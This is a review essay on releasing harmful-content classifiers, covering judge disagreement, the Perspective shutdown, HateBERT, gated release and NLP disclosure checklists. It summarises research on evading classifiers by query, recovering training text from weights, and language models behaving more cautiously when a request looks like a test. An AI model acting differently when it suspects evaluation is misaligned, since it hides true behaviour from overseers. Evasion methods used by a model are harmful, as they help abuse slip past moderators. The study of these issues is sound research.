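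Changing the judge can also remove a study's main finding. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) examines whether language models behave more cautiously when a request looks like a test. The researchers had a Qwen model judge 5,040 responses from six models, then repeated the judging with Llama Guard 3. Agreement beyond chance between the judges ranged from 0.42 for one model's responses to −0.24 for another's. The judges disagreed partly because Llama Guard flagged refusals that merely named the dangerous topic, such as a sentence declining to help make a gun untraceable.

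With the second judge, most of the differences between model families faded. One result kept its direction, with OLMo-3-Instruct giving the fewest harmful responses when a request looked like a test. Qwen labeled 10 responses harmful in that condition, against 20 and 18 in the other two, and Llama Guard labeled 38, against 45 and 41. Both judges have open weights, so others can rerun them and read the responses on which the judges disagree.

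Some researchers use a general-purpose model as the judge and describe the task in a prompt. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested how much the prompt's wording matters. Six models responded to HarmBench's 400 requests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a closed model from Anthropic, judged every response under 12 prompts that differed in wording but shared the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Even two prompts with the same structure and the same kind of expert role gave 13.3% and 33.3%.

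DeepSeek V3 ranked last for safety under all 12 wordings, but some models with similar scores changed rank. Zhang can't say which wording is the most accurate, because no people labelled the responses.

The effect was also concentrated in one topic. For copyright requests, the measured rate shifted by 39.6 points between instructions. These requests make up a quarter of the benchmark, so they could account for about ten of the roughly twelve points by which the overall rate shifted, averaged over the six models. For most other topics, the shift was between two and five points. For harassment it was zero, but only because the judge found practically no harmful responses under any wording. The study gives researchers a strong reason to publish their judging prompts, but it is only weak evidence about how wording affects judgments of hateful text.

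Zhang also compared three judge models and found that their ratings agreed less with each other than one judge's ratings did under different instructions. However, GLM-5, the strictest judge, received only the instructions that had also made Claude stricter, so the wording may explain its higher rates. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that language models judge explicit harms such as violence more reliably than bad advice in regulated fields such as finance.

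These differences come mostly from policies, wording and training data, and are larger than the random-seed effects usually seen in retraining experiments. Open weights let another researcher run a second classifier on the same texts and check whether the conclusion still holds, though they don't remove the differences.

### Where the closed service did better

The best argument for Perspective is its accuracy on ordinary social-media posts. *HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) randomly sampled all tweets posted on 21 September 2022, taking 20,000 for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three annotators labelled every tweet. On average, only 0.7% were hateful.

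Tonneau and colleagues then compared Perspective's identity-attack score with up to five of the most downloaded open hate-speech classifiers for each language or country. They used average precision, which requires no cutoff score. They ranked the tweets from highest to lowest score, calculated at each hateful tweet the share of tweets up to that point that were hateful, and averaged these shares. A random ranking would score about 0.7%.

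| Tweets | Best open classifier (%) | Perspective (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 5.8 | 10.2 |
| English | 9.0 | 10.1 |
| French | 16.0 | 37.7 |
| German | 19.3 | 18.8 |
| Indonesian | 3.5 | 11.1 |
| Portuguese | 3.1 | 14.5 |
| Spanish | 11.6 | 34.1 |
| Turkish | 1.9 | 6.5 |
| United States | 9.8 | 12.3 |
| India | 7.8 | 42.9 |
| Nigeria | 30.9 | 8.6 |

Perspective scored highest almost everywhere, even in Turkish, which it does not officially support. A researcher in 2024 who chose an open classifier for reproducibility could have got much worse measurements, above all in French, Spanish and Indian English. The clear exception was Nigeria, where an open classifier scored more than three times as high as Perspective.

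Small gaps in the table mean little because hateful tweets are so rare. Only about 1% of the German tweets (some 200) were hateful, so a half-point gap there is not meaningful. All the scores are also low. No system reached 50% in both precision and recall in any language or country, so neither kind of classifier could reliably estimate how much hate speech a platform contains.

The comparison also predates most of the guard models. Besides Perspective and the fine-tuned classifiers, Tonneau and colleagues tested only two general-purpose language models with eight billion parameters each, which mostly did worse than Perspective. It is not yet known whether PolyGuard or Qwen3Guard would beat Perspective on these tweets, but researchers can still test this after the shutdown because the archive by Hartmann and colleagues includes Perspective's scores for HateDay.

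The other argument for a maintained service is that language changes. People invent new slurs and coded expressions, partly to avoid moderation, and the training data for a 2022 checkpoint can't include a term that first appeared in 2025. Hartmann and colleagues accept that Jigsaw had good reason to retrain Perspective and object only to how it did so.

Both frozen checkpoints and retrained services can mislead studies of long-term trends. If a frozen checkpoint flags fewer posts each year, people may have become more polite or may have switched to words it wasn't trained to recognize. If a service was silently retrained, the retraining may have caused the drop. Researchers can separate these explanations by keeping the old version when they introduce a new one, running both on the same posts, and having people label a fresh sample from each period. Pozzobon and colleagues similarly recommend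 that benchmarks like HELM rescore a fixed set of texts whenever a new model is added, and rescore all the earlier models if those scores have changed.

### Can a classifier be both reproducible and valid?

In a position paper, Hartmann and colleagues set out ten requirements for a successor to Perspective. The reproducibility requirement is to record the model, dataset and metric behind every evaluation and to pin a version that others can cite. The validity requirement is to state what the tool measures, under what conditions, and where it stops applying. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier meets both. They base this conclusion on a short discussion of Detoxify, Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and OpenAI's moderation service rather than on tests.

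OpenAI's service clearly fails on reproducibility as they describe it, because users call it by a single name ending in "latest" and OpenAI may change the model behind that name. The service is free, as Perspective was, and could leave researchers in the same position as Perspective did.

Hartmann and colleagues judge the reproducibility of guard models too harshly. They object that users write the policy prompt and that nobody versions prompts carefully. But a prompt is short, and a researcher can publish it with the exact version of the weights, the threshold and the software settings. Zhang released all 12 judging prompts. Omitting the prompt from a paper is poor record-keeping, which researchers can correct. Perspective's users, however careful, could not have obtained its 2020 model in 2023. Detoxify also has fixed weights and public code, and Hartmann and colleagues fault it on validity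 and language coverage, not on reproducibility.

Their argument about validity is stronger. Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but its annotators could label a comment toxic for either reason. Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's competition data, so it inherits this vague concept. Researchers have also used Perspective's toxicity score to measure other concepts, such as political incivility. In one study that Hartmann and colleagues cite, the score's F1 against human labels of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold. Using a frozen copy of Perspective would have made those results reproducible but no more accurate.

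Among the newer guard models, Qwen3Guard comes closer to meeting both requirements, since its weights are public and its policy is printed in the technical report. Its categories are still too broad for many research questions. "Unethical acts" covers hate speech, insults, defamation, extremism and some misinformation, so a count of texts in that category does not measure hate speech alone. The developers also advertise support for 119 languages, but 13 languages account for 94% of the training data. Researchers measuring hate speech in one of the others would first have to test the model on labelled posts in that language.

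Classifiers with a narrower task are more likely to meet both requirements. The HarmBench classifiers detect only whether a response fulfills a particular harmful request, and they come with fixed weights and the requests they were made for, so they plausibly meet both requirements within that benchmark. Hartmann and colleagues' claim therefore holds for general-purpose toxicity tools but probably not for every classifier.

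Until a better general tool exists, they advise researchers to use open weights with clear version numbers, disclose any judging prompt, and rely on human labels where possible. Publishing the judged texts would help as much. Pozzobon and colleagues could rescore old results only because other teams had published their models' outputs or shared them on request. Those outputs are still public in Cohere Labs' *black-box-api-challenges*, and anyone can score them with an open classifier after Perspective closes.

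## The risks of releasing a classifier, and the forms of limited release

Open weights let researchers repeat a measurement after a service like Perspective closes, but people who write hateful posts can download them too. Researchers who withhold a harmful-content classifier, or restrict who can have it, mostly worry that posters could use it to get abuse past moderators, that it could leak private text from its training data, that someone could repurpose it to do harm, or that people could rely on it for posts it can't classify reliably. Such misplaced reliance has already happened on a large scale, with a classifier that outsiders could not download. The evidence for the other three risks comes mainly from laboratory experiments and researchers' predictions.

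### HateBERT, an open release

Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2021) published nearly everything they made for *HateBERT*. They continued BERT's general training, in which the network learns to guess words hidden from it, on about 1.48 million comments from communities that Reddit had banned for abusive or hateful content. This took 100 passes through the comments and 18 days on one GPU. They then fine-tuned the new model as a classifier on three datasets and compared it with plain BERT.

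| Dataset | What it labels | BERT, macro F1 | HateBERT, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval 2019 | Offensive language | 0.803 | 0.809 |
| AbusEval | Abuse, in the same tweets | 0.727 | 0.765 |
| HatEval | Hate against migrants and women | 0.480 | 0.516 |

Each score is the mean of five runs. The gain on OffensEval is no larger than the usual variation between runs, but the other two gains are several times larger than that.

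The release included HateBERT, the fine-tuned classifiers and the comments. Caselli and colleagues wanted to encourage research on abusive language, for which large and representative collections are scarce. They could not realistically ask the members of banned communities for consent, so they left out screen names and community names. They also searched Reddit for a small sample of the comments and found none. This is only partly reassuring, because the comments came from a separate public archive, where someone could still search for a comment's text and trace its author.

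The download page that Caselli and colleagues keep on Hugging Face lists 8,140 downloads of the model in a single month.

### Testing wording against a classifier

Someone who wants to post abuse can run drafts through a public classifier until one gets a low score, even without access to the weights. *All You Need is "Leet"* (2025) tested evasion against Perspective and another scorer using only the scores they returned, and *MeaeQ* (2023) reports that queries alone are enough to copy a hosted text classifier cheaply.

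A service that anyone can query therefore already gives an evader much of what they want. In the Perspective test, the researchers obtained a limit of 50 queries a second without much effort, which allows 180,000 texts an hour. Releasing the weights also gives an evader privacy and permanent access. The owner of a service can log queries, slow them down or close an account, but can do none of this once someone runs the classifier on their own computer.

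How useful a research classifier is to an evader depends on what the platform runs. Discourse built Detoxify into its forum software, so a member of such a forum could have tested posts at home on the same model. Testing posts in advance is harder when a platform has its own classifier, because classifiers trained on different data often disagree. HateBERT fine-tuned on HatEval, for example, caught only 18% of the offensive tweets in the OffensEval test set. This shows that a low score from one classifier doesn't reliably predict a low score from another. It doesn't show how often a successful evasion would carry over, because much of the gap comes from HatEval's narrower definition and nobody had altered the tweets to avoid detection.

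Automatic detection is only one part of moderation. Vidgen and Derczynski (2020), in *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review*, note that many companies use classifiers to pick out posts for human moderators, who can recognise disguised insults that a program misses.

Papers that document a classifier's failures raise the same worry. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), an audit of language models that classify hate speech, judges that its findings pose minimal risk of helping people evade detection, because all its test sentences come from public benchmarks and follow generic patterns. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026), a study of coded language, takes more care, controlling access to its material, using only synthetic data and leaving out the most effective techniques. Both decisions seem right, because evaders could immediately use a list of working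 disguises but would gain little from error rates on template sentences, which show developers what to fix.

### What the weights retain of the training posts

A checkpoint may retain traces of its training posts even after users have deleted those posts. In *Privacy Leakage in Text Classification*, Elmahdy, Inan and Sim (2022) tested how much an outsider could recover through queries. They fine-tuned BERT on 10,000 Reddit posts to predict which of 100 communities a post came from. They planted copies of a ten-word nonsense sequence among the training posts and labelled them with the rarest community.

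They then gave the classifier the sequence without its last word and tried every word in a vocabulary of about 17,000 in its place. The candidates were the words that made the classifier most confident in the planted label. A run succeeded if the missing word was among them.

| Copies of the sequence in the training data | Successes in ten runs, 50 candidates | 100 candidates | 200 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
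| 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 50 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| 100 | 7 | 9 | 10 |

A random list of 200 words would contain the right one about 1% of the time, so the classifier had clearly retained some information about the missing word. But the test favored the attacker, who already knew nine of the ten words and only needed the tenth to appear on a list. With two words missing, 100 copies and 100 candidates, the method succeeded in three runs out of ten, and it never succeeded with three words missing.

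Elmahdy and colleagues had also planted the same opening with a different ending in each of the other 99 communities, which forced the classifier to rely on the last word. Without these extra sequences, even 100 copies gave only one success in ten runs. The experiment therefore suggests a low risk for an ordinary post, which appears in a training set once.

Hateful posts may be somewhat more exposed than others because they are usually the smaller class. Elmahdy and colleagues chose the rarest community because they expected the classifier to memorise most there. They did not test common communities, so the link between rarity and exposure remains a guess.

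*Deconstructing Classifiers* (Elmahdy and Salem, 2023) examined what an attacker gains from having the weights. Fine-tuning replaces BERT's word-guessing layer with a layer that outputs labels, but the original layer is public. Elmahdy and Salem put it back so the fine-tuned network could propose words for a gap, then used the label layer to rank the proposals. This reduced the number of candidates by up to a factor of 50 compared with trying the whole vocabulary. Releasing weights therefore makes training text easier to recover than offering a hosted service does.

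The target was still a single missing word in a planted sentence. For the grammatical sentences, plain BERT, which had never seen the planted text, needed fewer candidates to find the word than the fine-tuned network did. A correct guess in a normal sentence may therefore come from general knowledge of English and be weak evidence of what the classifier memorised. Both studies planted their own text and used classifiers for topics or restaurant-style star ratings, so neither recovered a real person's post from a hate-speech classifier.

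HateBERT is unusual because it was trained to predict hidden words over 100 passes through the comments, which gave it far more opportunity to memorise them than a short fine-tuning run would. But Caselli and colleagues also published the comments, so the weights can't reveal much that the dataset doesn't. Whether weights reveal private text matters most when researchers keep the training posts private or share only the post IDs.

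Classifiers built on text-generating models, such as guard models, probably carry a higher risk of leaking their training text. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes attacks that recovered large amounts of training text from generative models, even through restricted public interfaces. It also reports that larger models tend to leak more and that access to several checkpoints can make extraction easier. Publishing one checkpoint per random seed is otherwise good practice, but it has this drawback if the model is generative and the posts it was trained on are private.

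The training method can lower the risk that a released classifier reproduces the posts it was trained on. *From Specialization to Generalization* (Edman, Dementieva and Fraser, 2026) describes HIPPO, a Qwen model with four billion parameters, fine-tuned on about 650,000 examples from 36 English hate-speech datasets. Training rewarded only the model's answers, which are mostly a "yes", a "no" or a letter, so it did not directly reward reproducing the posts. The exception is one task in which the correct answer copies out the toxic part of a comment.

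A leak matters more if someone can connect the text to a person, a point for which Elmahdy and colleagues cite a 2014 opinion on anonymisation by the European Union's data-protection authorities. Removing usernames helps, but the text of a comment can still name its author or target. People could also use the same techniques to protect themselves, by planting an unusual sequence in their own posts and later checking whether a classifier was trained on those posts without permission, or whether its owner honoured a request to delete them. Elmahdy and colleagues designed their experiment with this use in mind, and released weights would make such an audit easier.

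### Turning a detector to other purposes

A classifier that recognises harmful text can help a text generator avoid it. The generator writes several answers, the classifier scores them, and a program keeps the least harmful one. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) gives this as the main use of its safety probes, which are small classifiers attached to existing language models. A program could also use the same scores to keep the most harmful answer.

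Withholding a classifier's weights does little to stop people from using it to steer a generator toward harmful text, because hosted scores work as well. Hartmann and colleagues report that researchers used Perspective's scores as training labels for methods that control what a generator writes, including DExperts. Sorting a generator's answers by score only selects from what it would have written anyway. Someone whose generator readily writes hate speech probably gains little from measuring precisely how hateful that speech is.

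A model used to build classifiers can sometimes generate offensive text too. Caselli and colleagues gave plain BERT and HateBERT a sentence beginning "Women are" and had each predict the next word. BERT's top prediction was "excluded", while HateBERT's top three were all insults. However, a model that fills in single words is a poor tool for writing propaganda, and the classifiers fine-tuned from it output only labels.

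HIPPO comes closer to being a dual-use model, one with both helpful and harmful uses. It is a generative model that can label posts, rewrite toxic sentences in neutral language and reply to hateful ones with counterarguments. Edman and colleagues warn that it could be used to generate hate speech or to censor, but report no cases of either. They release the code and models under OpenRAIL-S, a licence that forbids certain uses.

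A plain classifier is enough for censorship. A government could apply a released model to its critics' posts or, more effectively, retrain it with "criticism of the government" as the harmful class. But a government doesn't need released weights to do this, because it could train its own classifier. HIPPO took about a day to train on one Nvidia H100 GPU, and a version with 0.6 billion parameters took around ten hours. Withholding the weights would therefore hinder a small organisation without technical staff more than a state.

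Despite these fears, the release clearly helps researchers who want to repeat a measurement on the nine benchmarks used to test HIPPO. They can keep a copy of HIPPO, which they can't do with a closed commercial model such as OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. HIPPO also scored higher, averaging 70.3 on 17 tasks from these benchmarks, against 55.3 for GPT-5 mini. The comparison favoured HIPPO, because it had been trained on examples from the same benchmarks and had learned their labelling conventions, while Edman and colleagues only prompted GPT-5 mini.

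Papers on similar classifiers often treat safeguards as unnecessary. *GatedCLIP* (2026), which presents a detector of hateful memes, argues that a model which only sorts memes into hateful and benign poses no significant risk because it generates nothing. ("Gated" refers to the network's design, not to access.) This addresses the worry about generated hate speech but not the one about censorship, since a censor only needs a model that sorts. *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025) mentions over-censorship and misuse among its possible harms but still considers release controls unnecessary.

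*Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) makes a better argument, that its classifier checkpoints, including one for hate speech, add no risk of misuse beyond that of their datasets. This is roughly true if the dataset and the starting model are public and training takes little compute, because anyone could then make a similar classifier. The argument doesn't hold for a checkpoint trained on private posts.

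### Use beyond the tested scope

The best-documented harm comes from people who use classifiers in good faith on texts the classifiers handle badly. Perspective is the main example. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it flags African American English, LGBTQ content and reclaimed slurs too often, and it misses hate against marginalised groups. Google and DeepMind have reported using it to remove toxic text from the data for language models, but how much the finished models lost as a result is not on record.

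Keeping the weights private did not prevent this. Perspective was easy to use and backed by a well-known company, but its users could not inspect it. People had to apply for access, and Jigsaw did not explain how it decided whom to accept.

An open release makes such faults easier to find, as HateBERT shows. The paper's appendix lists how many comments came from each banned community, and one of them, a forum for mocking fat people, supplied 1,465,531 of the 1,492,740 comments (98%). The model had therefore learned mostly from one kind of abuse, although its name and description present it as trained on abusive language in general. Caselli and colleagues acknowledged this bias and had begun adding about 1.3 million comments from other communities.

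They also tested each fine-tuned classifier on the two datasets it had not trained on.

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | BERT, macro F1 | HateBERT, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | AbusEval | 0.726 | 0.750 |
| OffensEval | HatEval | 0.545 | 0.547 |
| AbusEval | OffensEval | 0.710 | 0.713 |
| AbusEval | HatEval | 0.611 | 0.624 |
| HatEval | OffensEval | 0.572 | 0.543 |
| HatEval | AbusEval | 0.590 | 0.555 |

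Caselli and colleagues conclude that HateBERT carries over to other datasets better than BERT, especially from broader categories of abuse to narrower ones. The table only partly supports this. HateBERT scores more than a point higher than BERT in two rows, about the same in two, and about three points lower in the two where the models were trained on HatEval. Each figure comes from a single model, the best of its group, so the smaller differences could easily change with another random seed. Because the weights are public, anyone who plans to use HateBERT on a new kind of text can test it on that text first.

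Many people will skip that test. The paper warns that HateBERT is "intrinsically biased" and that people should always supervise such tools. The download page describes the model in two sentences and refers readers to the paper for details, without repeating the warning. Another paper, *When Does Demographic Information Help?* (2026), describes its hate-speech model as an analytical tool, not a system ready for moderation. Researchers can easily copy a sentence like that onto a download page, where a busy developer is more likely to see it.

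Vidgen and Derczynski's advice on choosing training data also applies to ready-made classifiers. The labels should match the task, since data labelled for racism is a poor fit for a profanity filter. The texts should be similar in length and style to those the classifier will be used on. The share of abusive examples also matters, because a classifier trained on data that is half abusive is likely to flag too many posts on a normal forum. They also recommend deciding in advance which errors do more damage, since wrongly banning members can hurt a community more than letting some abuse through.

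### Sharing the abusive posts themselves

Outsiders usually need the data as well as the weights, and the data is often the more sensitive part. Vidgen and Derczynski reviewed 63 public datasets of abusive language released between 2016 and 2020. They argue that sharing makes research easier to reproduce and reveals faults that the creators did not look for. In one case, other researchers used details about the annotators of a Wikipedia comment dataset to study how people's backgrounds affect their labels. Sharing is also fairer to researchers in poorer countries and at charities, who can rarely afford to collect and label their own data.

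Edman and colleagues could build HIPPO only because the creators of 36 datasets had shared them. They chose the nine datasets for testing mainly because others could reproduce the split between training and test posts. A dataset was less likely to serve as a benchmark if its creators had lost the small file recording that split.

Vidgen and Derczynski describe several difficulties with sharing data. The posts can be deeply shocking, and most researchers never ask the people who wrote them for consent. Data-protection law and the platforms' terms of service leave many researchers unsure what they may share, and some receive conflicting advice from their own institutions. Several highly cited papers never released their data.

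Sharing only post identifiers avoids some of these problems, but posts disappear from the dataset over time. One dataset of replies to hate speech lost more than 60% of its content within 12 months. Vidgen and Derczynski point out that the losses are uneven because platforms remove a larger share of abusive posts than of harmless ones, and probably remove the openly abusive ones first. The remaining data therefore contains a smaller share of abuse, and that abuse is subtler.

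Vidgen and Derczynski's example of a dangerous archive, taken from a neighbouring field, is Jihadology, a website that collected propaganda by groups such as ISIS for researchers. In 2019, counter-terrorism officials at Britain's Home Office tried to shut it down, fearing that it gave people access to banned material that could radicalise them. With help from the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, the site moved material into a secure area for approved researchers. Vidgen and Derczynski say the site "may have" helped people to radicalise, but this was the officials' concern rather than an established fact. They add that the solution was expensive and custom-built, so most dataset creators could not copy it.

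They consider four other arrangements:

- Synthetic posts avoid the platforms' terms of service, but they can introduce new biases, and extremists could still use them. Only four of the 63 datasets were synthetic.
- People could donate their own posts. This solves the problem of consent, but those who write abuse are the least likely to volunteer.
- Platforms could share posts they have removed, or waive their terms for existing datasets so that these stop shrinking.
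- A data trust, an institution that stores datasets and decides who may use them, could approve a researcher once for all the datasets it holds.

Vidgen and Derczynski call platform-backed sharing the most effective long-term solution and a data trust the most promising one. The two could be combined, with a trust holding the data that platforms provide. But platforms have little reason to cooperate, and in 2023 Twitter ended free access for researchers. As a first step, Vidgen and Derczynski set up a website, hatespeechdata.com, that lists public datasets. It makes data easier to find but doesn't store it securely or control access.

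### What a gate can do

Gated release applies the same idea with less effort. ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist*, which NLP authors fill in, mentions it as one way to reduce risk. The requirements for access may be minimal. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) explains that on Hugging Face, users often get a gated model by agreeing to share their username and email address with its authors. Other models require further information or agreement to specific terms.

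Such a gate records who took the files but has no effect on what they do next. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) makes this point about open image generators that people misuse to create sexual abuse imagery. Developers of those generators can at least add a watermark, a hidden signal that links a published image to the model that made it. Misuse of a classifier would be even harder to trace, because a classifier outputs only a label or a number, and the user need not publish either.

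Several recent papers use stricter gates, and their reasons tend to concern the data or the attack code more than the classifier.

*Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (Calabrese, Sherborne et al., 2025) tries to prevent misuse by releasing its code, fine-tuned models and data only to people who ask for them and declare their intended use. The training data is about 364,000 synthetic posts, first drafted by a language model without safety training, in which each derogatory phrase occurs equally often with every group. This balance teaches a classifier that comparing people to terrorists is insulting regardless of the target. It also makes the dataset a large stock of ready-made insults against dozens of groups, which explains the restricted release.

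Outsiders have good reason to want that data. The paper's central claim is that training on these posts, mixed with real ones, helps a classifier recognise new combinations of targets and insults. An expert checked 800 of the posts generated for the accompanying test set and found that only 76% were labelled correctly, though the final test set contains about 8,000 posts that people have validated. The training posts came from the same process, but there are far too many to check by hand. Someone who doubts the claim would first want to know how many of the training labels are wrong, and gated access lets approved applicants investigate this.

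*HateBench* (2025), a benchmark of hate-speech detectors, provides its code and data by request on the research archive Zenodo, because the data contains hate speech and the code includes attacks on real systems. *Code as a Weapon* (2026), which collects requests for malicious software to test coding models, combines manual approval with a licence that prohibits using the data to build systems for generating such software. The release also contains all 33,375 judgments by the models that labelled the requests, so an approved reader can recalculate every reported statistic without running those models again.

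Requiring permission to use a classifier also makes its results harder to verify. Someone has to answer requests for years, but authors change jobs and lose interest. Brivio and Çöltekin got no reply when they emailed about a classifier whose code was already public. A sceptic who needs the authors' permission is in a weaker position still, because they can refuse without giving a reason. Leaving the decision to an archive or a data trust, under published criteria, would remove most of this problem.

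### Comparing the options

The choice is wider than releasing everything or nothing. The table assumes that a full release includes the code, data, weights and per-item predictions.

| Option | What outsiders can verify | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | The published labels and score, the training procedure, and the classifier's behaviour on new posts | All the files, permanently, including any traces of private posts in the weights |
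| Gated release | The same, but only for approved applicants | The same files to fewer people, whose names are on record; nothing prevents further copying |
| Hosted access | Labels for old and new posts, as long as the service keeps the same version running | Scores, which people can use to test wording or train an imitation |
| Code without weights | The training procedure and, with the data, roughly the same score | The method; anyone with suitable data can train a similar classifier |
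| Saved predictions only | The score and the balance of errors on the original test set, if the true labels are included | The classifier's output on those texts |
| Nothing | Only whether new code written from the paper gives a similar score | The method as the paper describes it |

Publishing the code without the weights is a poor compromise for most fine-tuned classifiers, because it hinders people who want to check the research more than people who want to abuse the classifier. Someone who wants to test wording, rank a generator's answers or censor a forum can use any classifier of about the same quality, and Gomez and colleagues showed that the code and public data are enough to train one in little more than an hour. But checking a published error analysis requires the original weights, because a retrained classifier labels some posts differently.

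Releasing the weights does give an abuser something new when outsiders can't train a substitute, for instance because the posts are private or training is very expensive. The weights may also contain traces of text that nobody else has. In these cases, it is easier to justify access controlled by an institution, or a hosted service with fixed versions. Hosting still requires money and staff, and as the closure of Perspective shows, researchers can't use a service to verify results once its owner stops paying for it.

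Saved predictions are an underused form of limited release. They reveal almost nothing about private training posts and take up little space, and authors can publish them without the texts, as Hartmann and colleagues did with their archive of Perspective scores. But readers can't use them to verify that the classifier produced them or to find out how it would label a new post.

Authors can release some files openly and restrict others. A study like *HateBench* could restrict access to its attack code and still publish the evaluation code and the detectors' predictions openly. Calabrese and colleagues could also openly publish their fine-tuned models, which output labels for a post and contain far less usable abuse than the 364,000 posts used to build them. Some authors leave out weights without a safety reason. *GatedCLIP* promises training scripts and evaluation code and reports no significant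 risk of misuse, but its list of planned releases doesn't mention the trained model.

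## What NLP conferences ask authors to disclose, and what authors supply

Authors who keep a classifier's weights private rarely have to explain why. Since 2020, the main NLP conferences have required authors to fill in a form about their research, but the current version doesn't ask whether they release code or a trained model. Around 2021, about half of authors shared code, and in one small test most of the code tested did not run.

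### How the form changed

The conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics, which include ACL (its annual meeting), EMNLP and NAACL, introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2020, based on a proposal by Jesse Dodge and colleagues. For each item, authors marked whether their paper contained the information. The items in NAACL 2021's *Reproducibility Checklist* included links to the source code and dataset, the data split, the number of training runs, and summary statistics such as the mean and variance, but none covered trained weights.

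According to ACL 2021's *Reproducibility FAQs*, authors had to fill in a reproducibility checklist to submit a paper, but they could decide which items to address. The organisers recommended including code with the final version of a paper. They also accepted code at submission, unless a link would reveal the authors' names to the reviewers.

The second version came from ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing service that the conferences share. It had only encouraged authors to complete separate checklists on ethics and reproducibility. ACL Rolling Review's *Arr Changes December* (2021) announced that authors now had to complete a single Responsible NLP Research checklist. The NAACL 2022 conference chairs explained in *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research* that they wanted reviewers to notice ethical problems earlier and more consistently. They also reassured authors that they could mostly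 answer by pointing to sections of their paper.

The new checklist added questions about risks and licences but dropped the items on links to code and data. Some conferences have since shortened it further. ACL 2026 used only a subset of the questions, according to a note on the *Responsible NLP Checklist* form published with a paper by Ruan and Gurevych (2026).

| Does the form cover it? | NAACL 2021 | Rolling Review, since December 2021 | ACL 2026 |
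|---|---|---|---|
| Link to source code | Yes | No | No |
| Link to the dataset | Yes | No | No |
| Release of trained weights | No | No | No |
| Risks of the work | In a separate ethics review | Yes | Yes |
| Licence or terms of use | No | Yes | No |
| Size of the training and test sets | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training settings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Error bars or similar statistics | Yes | Yes | Yes |
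| Model size and computing budget | Size and running time | Yes | No |
| Settings of existing software packages | No, only the code's dependencies | Yes | No |

At first, only reviewers and organisers saw authors' checklist answers. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, recommended publishing the answers to make authors more accountable, and wrote that ACL 2023 would publish them. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) required this for EMNLP 2025 and later ACL conferences.

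### What the questions mean for a classifier

The question on risks is only whether the authors discussed any. In its guidance, ACL Rolling Review gives examples that fit harmful-content classifiers well, including surveillance, attacks on a model's privacy and unfairness to marginalised groups. It also suggests citing earlier work on ways to reduce risk, such as gated release of models and monitoring for misuse. Authors don't have to gate anything or explain why they chose an open release.

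The form groups code, data and models as "scientific artifacts", and one question covers both using and creating them. A team that only downloaded BERT and a team that published ten new classifiers would both answer "yes". Follow-up questions concern licences and intended use. Under the guidance, anything derived from data that authors obtained for research should be used only for research. This could matter for a classifier trained on such data, because an open licence would let a company deploy it commercially.

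Another question is whether the authors checked their data for offensive content and for information that identifies people. According to the guidance, offensive content is not a fault when it is part of the research, as in work on hate speech. If searching for a post's text could still reveal who wrote it, the authors should discuss how someone might misuse the data.

The questions on experiments come closest to covering what an outsider needs to reproduce the work. Authors should state how they prepared the data, how they chose the final model and which dataset they used to tune its settings. They should say whether a score comes from one run, the best of several or an average. The guidance also recommends reporting the same model's score on the validation set, so that someone repeating the work can compare results without using the test set. Authors should give the version of any existing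 software they used, because two programs can calculate the same metric slightly differently.

Careful answers to the conferences' questions would settle many of the uncertainties that have held up reproductions of hate-speech classifiers, such as missing settings and unclear metrics, but they would not reveal an error the authors had missed. Agrawal and Awekar described the correct procedure in their paper and could have answered "yes" in good faith, even though their code copied tweets into both the training and test sets.

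### What can get a paper rejected

ACL Rolling Review accepts "no" as an answer to a disclosure question if authors properly justify it, and says that such an answer is not grounds for rejection. Authors risk desk rejection (rejection without a full review) if they systematically leave out both section references and justifications, or if they give incorrect or misleading answers.

Several 2026 rules on authors' conduct also carry the penalty of desk rejection. ACL Rolling Review limits each person to 20 submissions, or five as first author, and desk-rejects papers whose authors lack complete profiles on its submission site. Under EMNLP 2026's *Call for Main Conference Papers*, invented citations and breaches of the ACL's ethics policy can lead to desk rejection, and everyone involved may be barred from that conference and the next. EACL 2026, the European conference, requires a discussion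 of limitations. A justified "no" on error bars is not grounds for desk rejection.

Researchers who study abusive language also have their own meeting, the Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms, which scheduled its tenth edition for 29 October 2026 at EMNLP. Authors could submit papers directly by 26 June, or by 3 August if the papers already had reviews from ACL Rolling Review. The second group had already completed the Responsible NLP checklist.

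### How many papers come with code

The oldest of the large audits, *Reproducibility in Computational Linguistics: Are We Willing to Share?* (Wieling, Rawee and van Noord, 2018), predates all of these rules. It examined all 395 full papers from the ACL meetings of 2011 and 2016. Among papers that used code, the share with a working link to it rose from 18.6% in 2011 to 36.2% in 2016. Links to data were more common, at 64.1% and 78.9%.

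They then emailed authors whose papers had missing material and let them believe that someone was about to reproduce their study. One of the signatories was a former president of the ACL, so the requests were hard to ignore. Authors still supplied the missing code in only 17.8% of cases for 2011 and 36.2% for 2016. Many said that sharing was impossible, for instance because they had changed jobs, lost the files or used a company's private tools. Others never replied, and 12 who had published in 2016 promised to send code but didn't.

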